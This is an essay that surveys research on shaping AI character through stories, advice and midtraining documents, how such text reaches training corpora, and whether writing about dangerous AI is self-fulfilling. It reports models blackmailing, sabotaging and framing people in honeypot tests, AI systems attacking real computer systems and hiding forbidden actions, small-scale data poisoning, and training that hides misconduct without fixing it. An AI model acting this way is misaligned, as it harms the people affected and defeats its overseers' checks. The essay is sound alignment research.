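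A full story might teach a model more than a summary because narration can show why a character acts and what they think while deciding. Kutasov and colleagues give this as their reason for using fiction. The drawback is that much of a story's text covers scenery, other people and plot.

### Silverbook's stories in a small model

Tice and colleagues tested two collections from Silverbook's team. One contains 5,219 rewritten novels with a kind AI companion (881 million tokens), and the other contains 28,872 shorter stories about the angel-like beings (346 million tokens). The researchers added each collection to the midtraining of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering out most other writing about AI.

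The novels' plots had little to do with AI safety. In his account of the project, Aaron Silverbook says he borrowed existing plots because language models are bad at ending stories at the right point. He had chatbots summarise popular public-domain fiction for about 2,000 of the books and took plots for the other 3,000 from an online collection. He then added three random storytelling conventions to each. An AI companion in such a book can be loyal and helpful throughout without ever having a chance to deceive its developers.

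The team planned the angel stories more deliberately. The beings act on a list of principles for good AI character, in many places and historical periods. Silverbook first meant to name them with an obscure symbol, but a commenter pointed out that an online subculture already used it heavily. Geodesic, which ran the experiment, planned to use a new token instead, so the name would have no associations from the web.

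Both collections did much worse than the targeted documents. When the researchers added the targeted documents to midtraining on filtered text, the model chose the misaligned action on 2% of the matched questions and 1% of the held-out ones, compared with 31% and 22% for the filtered model with no added documents.

The angel stories appeared to help in one condition, when the prompt told the model that it was one of the beings. It then chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. But the ordinary model had trained on unfiltered text, and filtering alone had already reduced misaligned choices, so some or all of the improvement could come from the filter. To find out, researchers would need to give the same prompt to a filtered model that had never trained on the stories.

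Tice and colleagues suggest three reasons for the poor results:

- **Resemblance to the test.** The targeted documents describe the same dilemmas as many of the questions, and the stories mostly don't.
- **Density.** Many of a story's tokens have nothing to do with how the AI behaves. The average novel here is about 169,000 tokens long, and the same 881 million tokens could hold about 1.2 million of the short documents.
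- **Difficulty.** A model this small may be unable to apply what a kind companion does on a raft to a decision about designing its own successor.

The novels may also have been too long. During midtraining, the model could process at most 16,384 tokens at once, about a tenth of an average novel, so it could never connect a promise in chapter two with the moment in chapter thirty when the AI keeps it. But the angel stories also did badly, and most of them would have fitted, since they average about 12,000 tokens.

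Silverbook had not expected the angel stories to work. The results made him more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI a good character, because dense, direct messages seemed to work better. He compared models to babies, who seem to prefer very simple and repetitive plots, and proposed trying the equivalent of *CocoMelon*, a cartoon series for toddlers.

The published comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the dense documents and the stories differed in subject as well as style. The documents described AIs in dilemmas, while the stories described angels in ancient or modern settings. Tice and colleagues say a fairer test would generate documents about the angels from the same source material as the documents about AIs.

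Dense text also doesn't have to be repetitive. Berglund and colleagues' experiments with invented chatbots suggest that a model learns more from varied wordings than from copies, so a corpus that only repeats "the angels are always good" could fail.

### Anthropic's stories

Kutasov and colleagues got a better result with far less text. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories, about a hundred novels' worth, and then on general chat examples. They compared it with a model that had the same chat training but no stories. They tested both on honeypot evaluations, which are staged situations that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The stories significantly reduced misconduct, although none of them targeted these situations.

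A base model wrote the stories from a prompt that contained all of Claude's constitution, followed by an introduction to a story about a superintelligent AI that lives by it. So, unlike Silverbook's companions, the AI was central to the story and acted on a detailed set of principles.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted a later set of about 12,000 stories, roughly 30 million tokens, to show what they call good "mental health". The characters set boundaries, manage self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations, while the narration describes their thoughts and feelings. Many of the stories are about an AI dealing with a difficult user. The researchers added the stories to a mixture of other documents and compared the result with the mixture alone.

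The table puts these results beside those from two other kinds of training text.

| Training text | Compared with | Effect on misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million tokens of stories | No stories | Significant reduction in honeypot evaluations |
| About 12,000 stories added to other documents | The other documents alone | A further reduction by a factor of 1.3 to 3 |
| A large set of constitution documents and stories | Neither | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
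| 3 million tokens of advice on ethical dilemmas | Claude Sonnet 4 without this training | Average across three honeypots fell from 22% to about 1% |

The first two results are evidence about stories, but the third is not, because the constitution documents could have caused most of the effect. Kutasov and colleagues also describe a collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, that cut blackmail from over 60% to 25%. The difference between 25% and 19% can't be attributed to fiction either, since the two collections differed in other ways.

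Even the first two results don't show that fiction works better than other text. In the 14-million-token experiment, the comparison model got no extra documents, so an essay with the same content might have helped just as much. In the experiment with 12,000 stories, simply adding more text may have helped, because blackmail kept falling as Kutasov and colleagues enlarged their collection of constitution documents, up to 350 million tokens. They are also unsure whether the emphasis on psychological health matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work as well.

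Training on stories can also change a model in ways that have little to do with their message. *Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 on stories in which some characters argue for protecting future generations and others for helping people alive today, then asked it to choose between charities. The model chose the future-focused charity 16% of the time before training and 69% after training on a version of the stories meant as a neutral baseline. Without this baseline, the researchers might have credited the whole change to the characters they were testing. Anthropic's story experiments would be more convincing with a similar baseline of stories about AIs that never face a moral choice.

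### Advice instead of stories

The advice on ethical dilemmas consisted of chats rather than fiction. In these chats, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and Claude helped them think it through. In one, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a numerical limit and explains why people should still approve the riskiest actions.

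Kutasov and colleagues used 3 million tokens of these advice chats to match the best result they got from 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. This is surprising because the advice concerns a user's dilemma, while in the tests the AI faces the dilemma itself and has to act.

Further experiments suggest that the improvement came from the quality of the reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations like those in the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used responses that discussed the ethical issues, it fell to about 3%. The advice chats depended just as much on good explanations. Claude had revised each answer to fit the constitution better, and training on the unrevised answers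 gave a misconduct rate of 19%.

The two experiments don't show that 3 million tokens of advice are better than 14 million tokens of stories, because they had different starting points. The advice experiment began with a finished assistant that already misbehaved in only 22% of tests, while the story experiment began with a base model that had not yet learned to chat. Training on the advice chats also directly changed what the Assistant writes, whereas a model trained on a story has to apply what it learned about a character to the Assistant. Nobody has published a comparison of equal amounts of advice and fiction on the same starting model.

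### Reasons, examples and narration

If stories improve a model's behaviour mainly through the explanations they contain, documents with no plot might work equally well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested how much explanations matter. They wrote three specifications for an AI's behaviour, all with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third broke them into more detailed rules. They trained models on equal amounts of text about each specification, then on equal amounts of example conversations.

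The explanations and the extra rules both improved conduct in scenarios where an AI agent faces replacement. The explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. One model with 32 billion parameters did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. A plain document can therefore teach reasons effectively. Li and colleagues did not test whether a story would add anything more.

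In the trading-voyage experiments, Baines and colleagues also found that models learned rules less well from documents without worked examples, even when the number of tokens was the same. This supports using stories, which usually show particular people making particular decisions, but it equally supports using Tice and colleagues' short documents, which do the same in a page.

The best evidence for an effect specific to fiction comes from *Story Imprinting*. The researchers wrote 4,000 conversations in which one person helps another with a spreadsheet or a personal crisis, then added three versions of narration. In one, the helper's posture and movements suggest that they enjoy spreadsheets and dislike giving comfort. The second suggests the opposite, and the third is neutral. The helper never mentions a preference and gives good advice every time.

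After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6, an openly available model, had to choose which of two tasks it would rather do. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories about people who enjoy spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories and 16% after stories about people who dislike spreadsheets. Its preference between logic puzzles and recommending comforting films or books also shifted, although neither task appears in the stories.

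So a model can pick up an attitude that appears only in a narrator's descriptions. This supports Kutasov and colleagues' idea that narrating a character's calm could make an assistant calmer. But preferring spreadsheets is very different from staying honest when about to be switched off. The texts are also barely stories, since they are 500 to 1,000 words long and have no clear plot.

In preliminary tests by the same researchers, stories about AI characters did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about human ones. If that holds up, a story about a composed and honest nurse might help as much as one about a composed and honest AI. Characters who give help influenced the Assistant somewhat more than characters who ask for it, but this doesn't explain why Silverbook's novels did badly, because his AI companions also give help.

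### What could explain the different results

The story experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues, first story experiment | *Story Imprinting* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | A much more capable Claude base model | GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, already assistants |
| Stories | Rewritten novels, or tales of angel-like beings | Superintelligent AIs that follow Claude's constitution | Short scenes between two people |
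| Amount | 881 or 346 million tokens | 14 million tokens | 4,000 to 8,000 stories in most experiments |
| Stage | Midtraining, among some 50 billion other tokens | A separate step after base training | After post-training |
| Later training | None before the test | General chat examples | None |
| Test | Choosing between two described actions | Acting in staged scenarios | Conversations and stated choices |

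Tice and colleagues found that stories did much worse than targeted documents, while Kutasov and colleagues found that stories did better than no documents. These findings would both be true if stories helped a little and targeted documents helped a lot.

That may not be the whole explanation, since Tice and colleagues call their results for fiction negative. The content of the stories is another likely cause. Anthropic's stories were about an AI's principles and how it applied them, while Silverbook's AI was a companion in someone else's adventure. The angel stories were closer to Anthropic's, but the beings in them were often minor characters.

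Model size probably matters too. Baines and colleagues found that training on up to 50 million tokens of documents had no effect on the behaviour of a model with 4 billion parameters, but larger models did respond. However, Li and colleagues got a clear result from a model with 8 billion parameters, only slightly larger than Tice and colleagues' models. Li's team trained one copy on documents that attributed certain tastes in cheese to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

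Both copies would have shown their new values much less strongly without the chats about cheese. In a harder test with models of 32 billion parameters, Li and colleagues again found that documents and example conversations worked much better together than alone. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Anthropic's story-trained model also had some chat training before its test, but the models that Tice and colleagues trained on fiction had none. Silverbook's stories might have done better if suitable conversations had followed them.

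Other text may also have weakened the stories' effect. The novels made up less than 2% of the midtraining text, whereas Anthropic used a separate training step for its stories alone. *Story Imprinting* found that characters influenced a base model much less when the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining. Some simple habits still carried over when they mixed the stories with ordinary chats.

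Each test may have favoured the kind of training text it resembles. A question that describes a dilemma and offers two actions looks much like one of Tice and colleagues' short documents. A honeypot, with its named executives and incriminating emails, looks more like the start of a thriller, and Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated it as one. A model trained on stories about good AIs may therefore continue the thriller with a good AI but behave no better in situations that don't resemble fiction.

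### How far good behaviour spreads

Kutasov and colleagues stress that their stories and constitution documents improved behaviour even though they looked nothing like the tests. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another researcher at Anthropic, was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

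Lindsey's remark is about alignment training in general, not stories in particular, but it bears on how far a good honeypot score can be trusted. Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the honeypots, which are invented scenarios. Yet Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

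Kutasov and colleagues had already seen a milder case with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios similar to the honeypots. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. They concluded that training so close to a test can hide a problem without fixing it.

The evidence that stories have lasting benefits is also weaker than the general results suggest. Kutasov and colleagues followed four versions of a smaller Claude model to see whether improvements survive reinforcement learning. Three had trained on constitution documents, and none had trained on stories alone. The effect of the constitution documents lasted, but it would take a separate test to show that an effect from fiction lasts.

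### An experiment that would isolate fiction

To find out whether fiction itself helps, researchers would have to give two models the same facts in the same number of tokens, with one model getting stories and the other plain statements. They could begin with several thousand fact sheets, each stating a situation, what the AI did, what it could have done instead and why it made that choice. One sheet might describe an AI that manages a hospital's records and finds an email about plans to replace it. The AI could delete the email but passes it on because the decision belongs to the hospital.

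A language model would turn each sheet into a story and a plain report. A second model would then try to reconstruct the sheet from each text, and the researchers would discard any pair whose two texts didn't contain the same facts. *Story Imprinting* kept the dialogue fixed while changing the narration, which shows that this degree of control is possible.

Equal length is harder to arrange, because a report needs fewer words. If a story takes 2,500 tokens and a report 740, then 30 million tokens hold 12,000 stories or about 40,000 reports. The experiment therefore needs two kinds of report, along with two further comparisons:

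- **Stories**, each about one decision.
- **Padded reports**, with the same decisions and enough irrelevant detail, such as the history of the hospital's computers, to match the stories' length.
- **Short reports**, with the spare tokens used for more decisions.
- **Neutral stories**, in which similar AIs never face a dilemma.
- **No extra text.**

Comparing the stories with the padded reports would show whether narrative form helps. Comparing the stories with the short reports would show which makes better use of a developer's tokens, and so whether Silverbook is right about dense text. Researchers could also train models on versions of the stories and padded reports that omit the AI's reasons. If stories work only when they include reasons, and reports with the same reasons work equally well, the plot contributes nothing.

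Researchers would need to give all the models the same later training, including reinforcement learning on technical problems, and test them before and after that training. Half of the tests should resemble neither stories nor reports. They could be long, undramatic programming or office tasks with a chance to cheat halfway through.

Each group would also need several training runs, because chance makes even identically trained models differ. Suppose the rate of misconduct varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Researchers would then need about four runs per group, the number Li and colleagues used in their main tests, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between stories and padded reports. They would need about sixteen to detect a 5-point difference. Nearly all the money would go on training and testing the models, because 30 million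 tokens of text would cost about $15 at the $500 per billion tokens that Tice and colleagues paid for their documents.

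## Whether outsiders can get their stories into training data

Someone who publishes a story on the web, unlike a researcher who trains a model, has to hope that a company's software finds and keeps the story, and that it still has a noticeable effect among trillions of other words.

### Two seeding projects

Silverbook wanted his project to pay for itself after his $5,000 grant ran out, so he planned a website where visitors would spend about two dollars to generate their own book, adding to the supply of kind AI characters. He later called the grant "a useful drop in the bucket" towards the cost of generating about a billion tokens. His team released both the novels and the later angel stories for anyone to use. According to rhorst, in *Machining Friction*, the novels are on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share code and datasets. The team has since run a contest for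 systems that write good short fiction without human editing, a different goal from producing training text in bulk.

Sentient Futures wants future AI systems to give moral weight to animals and digital minds. In 2026, it and the research group CaML offered $5,000 in prizes for texts made with a free website that turns a visitor's prompt into an essay or short story. The site scores each text with a "compassion probe", which measures how strongly the text activates a pattern linked to compassion inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The organisers plan to offer AI companies packets of the best texts for midtraining.

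Contreras Malagón, an independent writer, tried some of these texts on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude and Copilot, and reported that the highest-scoring texts had the least effect on behaviour. This was one person's small test, and the models apparently read the texts in prompts rather than training on them. Still, a score for how compassionate a text seems doesn't measure what a model would learn from it. The organisers could train one small model on high-scoring texts and another on low-scoring ones, then compare how they behave.

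The only confirmed use of any of this writing is in research. Tice and colleagues trained small models on both of Aaron Silverbook's collections, with mostly poor results. When Silverbook released the novels, he wrote that "some lab folks" were experimenting with them, but he didn't say which lab. No company appears to have announced training a released model on his stories or on those from Sentient Futures.

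### From a web page to a corpus

Many open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied by software. How an author publishes a story therefore affects whether it gets into these corpora. Silverbook first shared his novels as a single zip file. Tools that extract text from web pages would probably get nothing from it, so someone at an AI company would have to find the file and download it.

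An ordinary web page has a better chance, but crawlers miss many of those too. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked eight public sites that reportedly served machine-generated text meant to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data. Common Crawl had stored such text from three of them. Of 36 pages from one site stored in two crawls, one had reached FineWeb, a widely used training corpus built from Common Crawl. These pages were mostly nonsense, so a coherent story should do better, but the result shows that a corpus can leave out most of what Common Crawl stored from a site.

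Outsiders who let AI crawlers collect their stories may benefit when other people block the crawlers. According to a figure cited by Zhang and colleagues, more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. If newspapers and novelists withdraw their work, freely offered stories make up a larger share of what is left.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its Olmo models, so its report *Olmo 3* (2025) shows what happens next in unusual detail. The team began with English and foreign-language pages from 104 Common Crawl collections:

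| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Collected from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rules about address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

An original story in English has better odds of reaching the final mix than the overall rate of one document in eighty suggests, because many of the excluded documents were copies or in other languages. About a third of the 9.7 billion documents left after copies were removed were used.

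The first set of rules removed documents that were very long or very repetitive. A machine-written novel could be removed for either reason. Its author could publish each chapter separately, but a model would then be unlikely to connect them.

Removing duplicates from training data would eliminate nearly all copies of a story posted on a thousand sites. It probably wouldn't affect Silverbook's retellings, because the methods compare wording and he borrowed plots, so a new version of *Huckleberry Finn* counts as a new document. rhorst complains that any character or sentence in machine-written fiction could be swapped for another without damage. That is a serious fault in a novel, but software that compares words would treat two formulaic stories as different if their sentences had been swapped.

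Such stories are more likely to be removed during quality scoring. The Olmo team sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and trained a program to score them. Its examples of good text were mainly explanations from a question-and-answer forum, instructions and conversations with chatbots, while its examples of poor text came from the general web. A novel doesn't much resemble the good examples, so it may score low. In the report's illustration, the worst 40% of a topic's text is discarded and the best 5% appears seven times. The team also greatly increased the share of science and software pages, which left less room for other subjects.

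Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the filters for three other corpora and found that they kept 0.2%, 8.7% and 15.3% of raw web pages. The filters responded to the form of a text, not to whether it was correct. They presumably don't select for moral content either, so a story about a faithful AI should have no advantage over one about an AI that murders its crew.

Many developers never filter the web themselves. *OPEN-1B* (2026) fully documents the training run of a small model whose developers relied mainly on filters that other groups had already applied. From one source, a version of FineWeb selected for educational value, they kept only the highest-scoring 25% or so of documents. An adventure story would be unlikely to score that high. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model whose pretraining and midtraining data came entirely from openly documented datasets. A story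 left out of a few popular datasets is therefore missing from many models.

Filters may become less strict in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that models trained on the raw crawl could overtake models trained on filtered text, given enough computing power. The projected amount was enormous, up to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and according to the paper, filtering should still help when computing power is limited. An unfiltered corpus would let nearly every story in, but each would make up a smaller share of the data.

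After a story is published, it may also take a year or more for a model that could have been trained on it to come out. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but its web pages were collected no later than December 2024. Silverbook's novels were published too late to be included.

### Machine-written text

Being machine-written does not necessarily keep the novels out of training data, since developers regularly train on machine-written text. More than half of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix came from sources labelled as synthetic, such as mathematics problems and worked solutions. NVIDIA's corpora also include synthetic versions of web pages. But the developers chose this text for a purpose and tested whether it helped, which they would be unlikely to do for a novel that a crawler happened to collect.

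Machine-written pages have also become common. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages and estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. A company that rejected all such pages would lose about a quarter of crawlable pages, along with some human writing that detectors mislabel as AI-written.

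Visokay and colleagues found that AI-written text was most common on sites that few important sites link to. It appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, compared with 11.6% on the most connected. A new website full of generated stories would start out among the least connected. If developers begin to favour well-connected sites to avoid machine-written text, it would be among the first to be dropped from training data.

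Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, so a story can also enter a corpus in a different form. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for rewriting: models often can't use a fact they have seen only in identical words, even 100 times. Berglund and colleagues' results with invented chatbots fit this explanation. Rewriting might similarly help models use a story's lesson, or it might reduce a novel to a few questions about its plot and leave out the AI character's reasons for behaving well.

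### How much text it would take

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 550 billion parameters, gives the size of its pretraining corpus as 20 trillion tokens. If all 5,219 of Silverbook's novels had been included, their 881 million tokens would have made up 0.0044% of it. The table shows how many novels of the same average length it would take to reach 1%, the share that Tice and colleagues used in their main experiments:

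| Training text | Size in tokens | Share made up by the existing novels | Novels needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, pretraining | 36 trillion | 0.0024% | 2.1 million |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, pretraining | 20 trillion | 0.0044% | 1.2 million |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 0.015% | 350,000 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 100 billion | 0.9% | 5,900 |

The figure for Qwen3 comes from *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen* (2026), which adds that the developer has not disclosed the size or mixture of the corpus for its newer Qwen3.8. For a model like that, an outsider can't work out how much text would be needed or check afterwards whether any of it was used.

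One per cent of NVIDIA's corpus is 200 billion tokens, more than the 173 billion tokens of new computer code that the company collected from GitHub for the model. If two-thirds of the novels were left out of the training data, as two-thirds of the deduplicated pages were for Olmo 3, writers would need to publish about 3.6 million novels to reach that one per cent.

At the rate in Silverbook's original pitch, generating 200 billion tokens would cost about $3.5 million. At the $500 per billion tokens that Tice and colleagues paid for their short documents, it would cost $100,000. Getting developers to keep that much fiction about a single theme in their training data would be harder than paying for it.

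One per cent may also be more than a model needs. Tice and colleagues chose that share for their experiments and did not look for the minimum. Most of the change during midtraining came early, which they take as a sign that much less text might have been enough. They also leave open whether the amount needed grows with the model and its corpus or stays fixed. If it grows with the corpus, outsiders need millions of novels and will need more every year, but if it stays fixed, the existing collections may already be large enough, although their content would still have to have the intended effect.

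In late training, about 500 million tokens of documents were enough to change the small models' answers, which is the most encouraging figure for outsiders. Silverbook has written more than that. Timing matters because the same novels would be a negligible share of pretraining text but nearly 1% of Olmo 3's midtraining text, as the last row of the table shows. A crawler can't put them in the midtraining text, though. The Olmo team chose 24 sources for that stage, none of which is a collection of fiction, and only the developer can add one.

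### When a little text is enough

Security research suggests that small amounts of training text can sometimes have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues report that Souly and colleagues (2025) found a small, fixed number of documents can implant a narrow response in models of very different sizes.

Making an AI generally honest or kind is different from teaching it a narrow response. A narrow response can depend on a cue that appears almost nowhere else, so the model learns about that cue only from the planted documents. But AI systems appear often in ordinary writing, so each new story about a good one competes with novels, news reports and research papers that describe AIs in other ways. Post-training then shapes the assistant's conduct directly. A general disposition also has to carry over to situations that none of the stories describes.

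New stories change the mix less when the training data already contains more fiction about AI. Silverbook guessed that a training set of a trillion words would include a billion words of fiction about AI, 300 million of them about good AI. Adding his novels, which come to roughly 660 million words, would raise the good share from 30% to 58%. But NVIDIA's corpus of 20 trillion tokens is about 15 trillion words. If fiction about AI makes up the same fraction of that corpus, the novels would raise the good share only from 30% to 33%. Counting non-fiction about AI as well would make the change even smaller.

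The angel stories partly avoid this problem because no other text describes their invented beings. A modest number of stories might be enough to teach a model what such a being is like. However, the model would also have to treat itself as one, which depends on whoever writes its prompt. Users could try prompting it that way in their own conversations, but only the developer could do so for everyone.

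Chatbots sometimes repeat claims from sites set up to spread propaganda, but this alone does not show that the sites successfully seeded the training data. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a false claim may come from a page the chatbot has just opened, which affects that answer without changing the model. To find out whether training was responsible, testers would have to ask the same questions with web search turned off and compare the model with an older one trained before the claims appeared. Even a positive result would concern particular claims, perhaps on subjects that few other pages cover, and would provide little evidence about a model's character.

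Live search is also of little use to a storyteller. A chatbot may consult a news site when asked about a war, but it has no reason to look up a novel about a kind AI when asked for help with a spreadsheet.

### Offering a dataset to developers

Outsiders can publish as many stories as possible and hope that some end up in training data, or they can prepare a collection that a developer might choose to use. The second approach has already worked in research, where OpenAI's midtraining experiment used documents that Tice and colleagues had written.

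NVIDIA pretrained its released model Nemotron 3 Ultra on data that included questions about moral scenarios, based partly on *Moral Stories*, a dataset other researchers published in 2021. Writing about right and wrong from outside a company can therefore reach a large model, though in this case it did not arrive as stories. NVIDIA combined situations and norms from the dataset with actions from another, turned them into multiple-choice questions, and had a language model add reasoning to the answers. The aim was to make the model better at answering such questions, which is easier to measure than whether it has good character.

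According to the Olmo 3 report, the model's developers save small but valuable sources for midtraining, a stage that would suit a donated collection of stories. In their standard test of a new source, they trained a model on 5 billion tokens from it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared it with a model trained on web text alone. They adapted the test for smaller collections. But they wanted to improve mathematics, coding, question answering, instruction following and reasoning, and stories about honest AIs would probably do nothing for those scores. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, even the documents that improved models' conduct came with slightly lower scores on general benchmarks.

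A donor would therefore need to offer evidence as well as text. The most useful evidence would be a trial showing that the collection improved an open model's behavior on realistic tasks after full post-training, without making the model less capable. Anyone could run a small version on an open base model, and a developer could repeat the trial before using the collection in a product.

A dataset's licence also affects whether developers use it. Restrictive terms kept the Olmo team from using a helpful mathematics dataset, so the team had a model write a similar one. A company that liked Silverbook's idea could generate its own stories, as Anthropic did. Models can now produce text so easily that outsiders may have more influence by showing which kinds of story work than by writing millions of them.

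## Whether to write less about dangerous AI

The complaint that warnings such as *AI 2027* help to cause the misalignment they describe depends on five premises:

1. Warnings about AI get into training data.
2. Models trained on them behave worse.
3. Post-training doesn't remove the effect.
4. Models would behave noticeably better if worried authors wrote less.
5. That improvement would be worth more than anything the warnings do for human readers.

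The first premise is safe to assume for widely read text. The evidence on the second and third is mixed. Filtering out writing about AI helped in Tice and colleagues' tests on small models, but adding accounts of bad conduct did lasting harm only when they were added late in training. No one appears to have trained a commercial-scale model both with and without the public debate about AI risk in its training data. The fourth and fifth premises are the weakest.

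### How much one author matters

On Silverbook's guesses, a corpus the size of NVIDIA's contains about 15 billion words of fiction about AI, and the AI misbehaves in 70% of it. If a thousand authors each abandoned a 100,000-word novel about a murderous AI, that share would fall to 69.8%.

The AI Futures Project likewise calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean", with one possible exception: if a scenario turned out to be eerily accurate, a later AI might identify with the AI in it rather than with R2-D2 or the Terminator. An expert the group consulted worried more about research papers that name a particular model, because a later model may identify with the one named. Claude 4 referred to Jones Foods, the invented company in Anthropic's experiments, which fits this concern. Developers' own researchers may therefore have the most reason to be careful about what they write, and their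 employers can also keep their papers out of the next training run.

Alex Turner takes the danger more seriously than the AI Futures Project does, but gives authors nearly the same advice. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, which he wrote as TurnTrout (2025), urges developers to act quickly if tests confirm the effect. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked him to add that people should still openly discuss how AIs might go wrong. Turner first called this "too much defensive writing", then added a disclaimer. It said that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would make little difference among trillions of tokens.

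He wrote that public discussion does have a downside if the effect is strong and most developers ignore it, and that only evidence can show how large the downside is. He guessed that AI risk is still worth talking about.

In the comments, Martin Randall argued that writing about misaligned AI was a mistake in only one of three possible worlds. In the first, ordinary training text can't make an AI dangerous, so the warnings wasted time but did no harm. In the second, it can, and people need to know, which requires somebody to write about it. In the third, the training text would have been safe without the warnings, so writing them was a mistake, but films like *2001* ruled out that world long ago.

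Randall treats the danger as all or nothing. But if every extra document makes models slightly worse, a warning that tells readers nothing new could still do more harm than good. This is a reason to drop repetitive warnings, but not informative ones.

Another commenter suggested that websites discussing misalignment should deter AI crawlers, either with a robots.txt file asking them to stay away or by limiting how fast anyone can download pages. Neither method is foolproof, but people could still read the warnings, so both would sacrifice much less than not publishing them.

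### Who is to blame

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote on X that Claude's blackmail originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Maybe me too’*), referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. Musk then added, "Maybe me too." Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of blaming the internet at large, including journalism, fiction and social media posts.

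A year earlier, Kokotajlo had told Turner that some people would use the idea as "a sort of cheap rhetorical cudgel" against those who warn about AI.

The essay *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* argues that Anthropic's research did not support such a specific claim about the cause, and that the company would be at fault even if the claim were true. Anthropic chose the training text and built the model, whereas most authors did not know that anyone would train AI on their stories. The essay acknowledges that Anthropic never explicitly blamed authors, but criticizes the company for not correcting the many people who thought it had. It also calls the theory "all too convenient" for an AI company, because the theory pressures the company's critics to keep quiet.

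One commenter replied that Anthropic's researchers probably mention the theory simply because they believe it. The commenter also thought the effect was at least somewhat real, and agreed that developers rather than authors should deal with it.

People who disagree about the size of the effect mostly agree that developers, rather than authors, should address it. The practical reason is that a developer can exclude a million documents by changing a filter, while authors would have to coordinate across the world and could do nothing about old books. They also make a moral judgement that the developer is responsible because it decides to build the model and profits from it. Neither reason entirely excuses an author who knows that developers are ignoring a serious problem, but that author would probably achieve more by pressing developers to act than by writing less.

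The AI Futures Project adds that nobody should switch on a superintelligence whose conduct depends on odd details of its training text. It compares doing so to locking ourselves in a self-driving car that chooses its destination based on everything humans have written, then begging people never to mention Death Valley.

### What developers could do

In 2026, some people called on developers to filter most discussion of AI safety out of training data, along with stories about hostile AI, and to add millions of generated texts in which AIs help and protect people. They wanted public discussion to continue, partly because stopping it would slow safety research.

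*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* supports a much narrower filter. The essay tentatively suggests removing Skynet and Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer tortures the last humans. It would keep essays on why an AI with almost any goal might seek power, since a model could learn the same lesson from the Spanish conquest of the Americas. According to the essay, new stories about good AI would probably help only marginally. It argues that a superhuman AI with bad goals could work out for itself that power is useful.

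Turner answers similar objections by saying that filtering isn't meant to keep a model ignorant. A model can know that AIs are capable of deception without having had as much practice predicting that they will deceive. No one knows whether that difference matters in a very capable model.

Leaving writing about security measures out of a model's training data may sometimes be useful. Transformer cites Alek Westover of Redwood Research, who argues that a model that has never read about these measures would have to work out for itself how to defeat them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. But Raemon, another commenter on Turner's essay, wants slightly superhuman AIs to help make later ones safe, and they couldn't do that without understanding what might go wrong. A developer could train one model on filtered data for general use and another on unfiltered data for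 safety research, but training both would be expensive.

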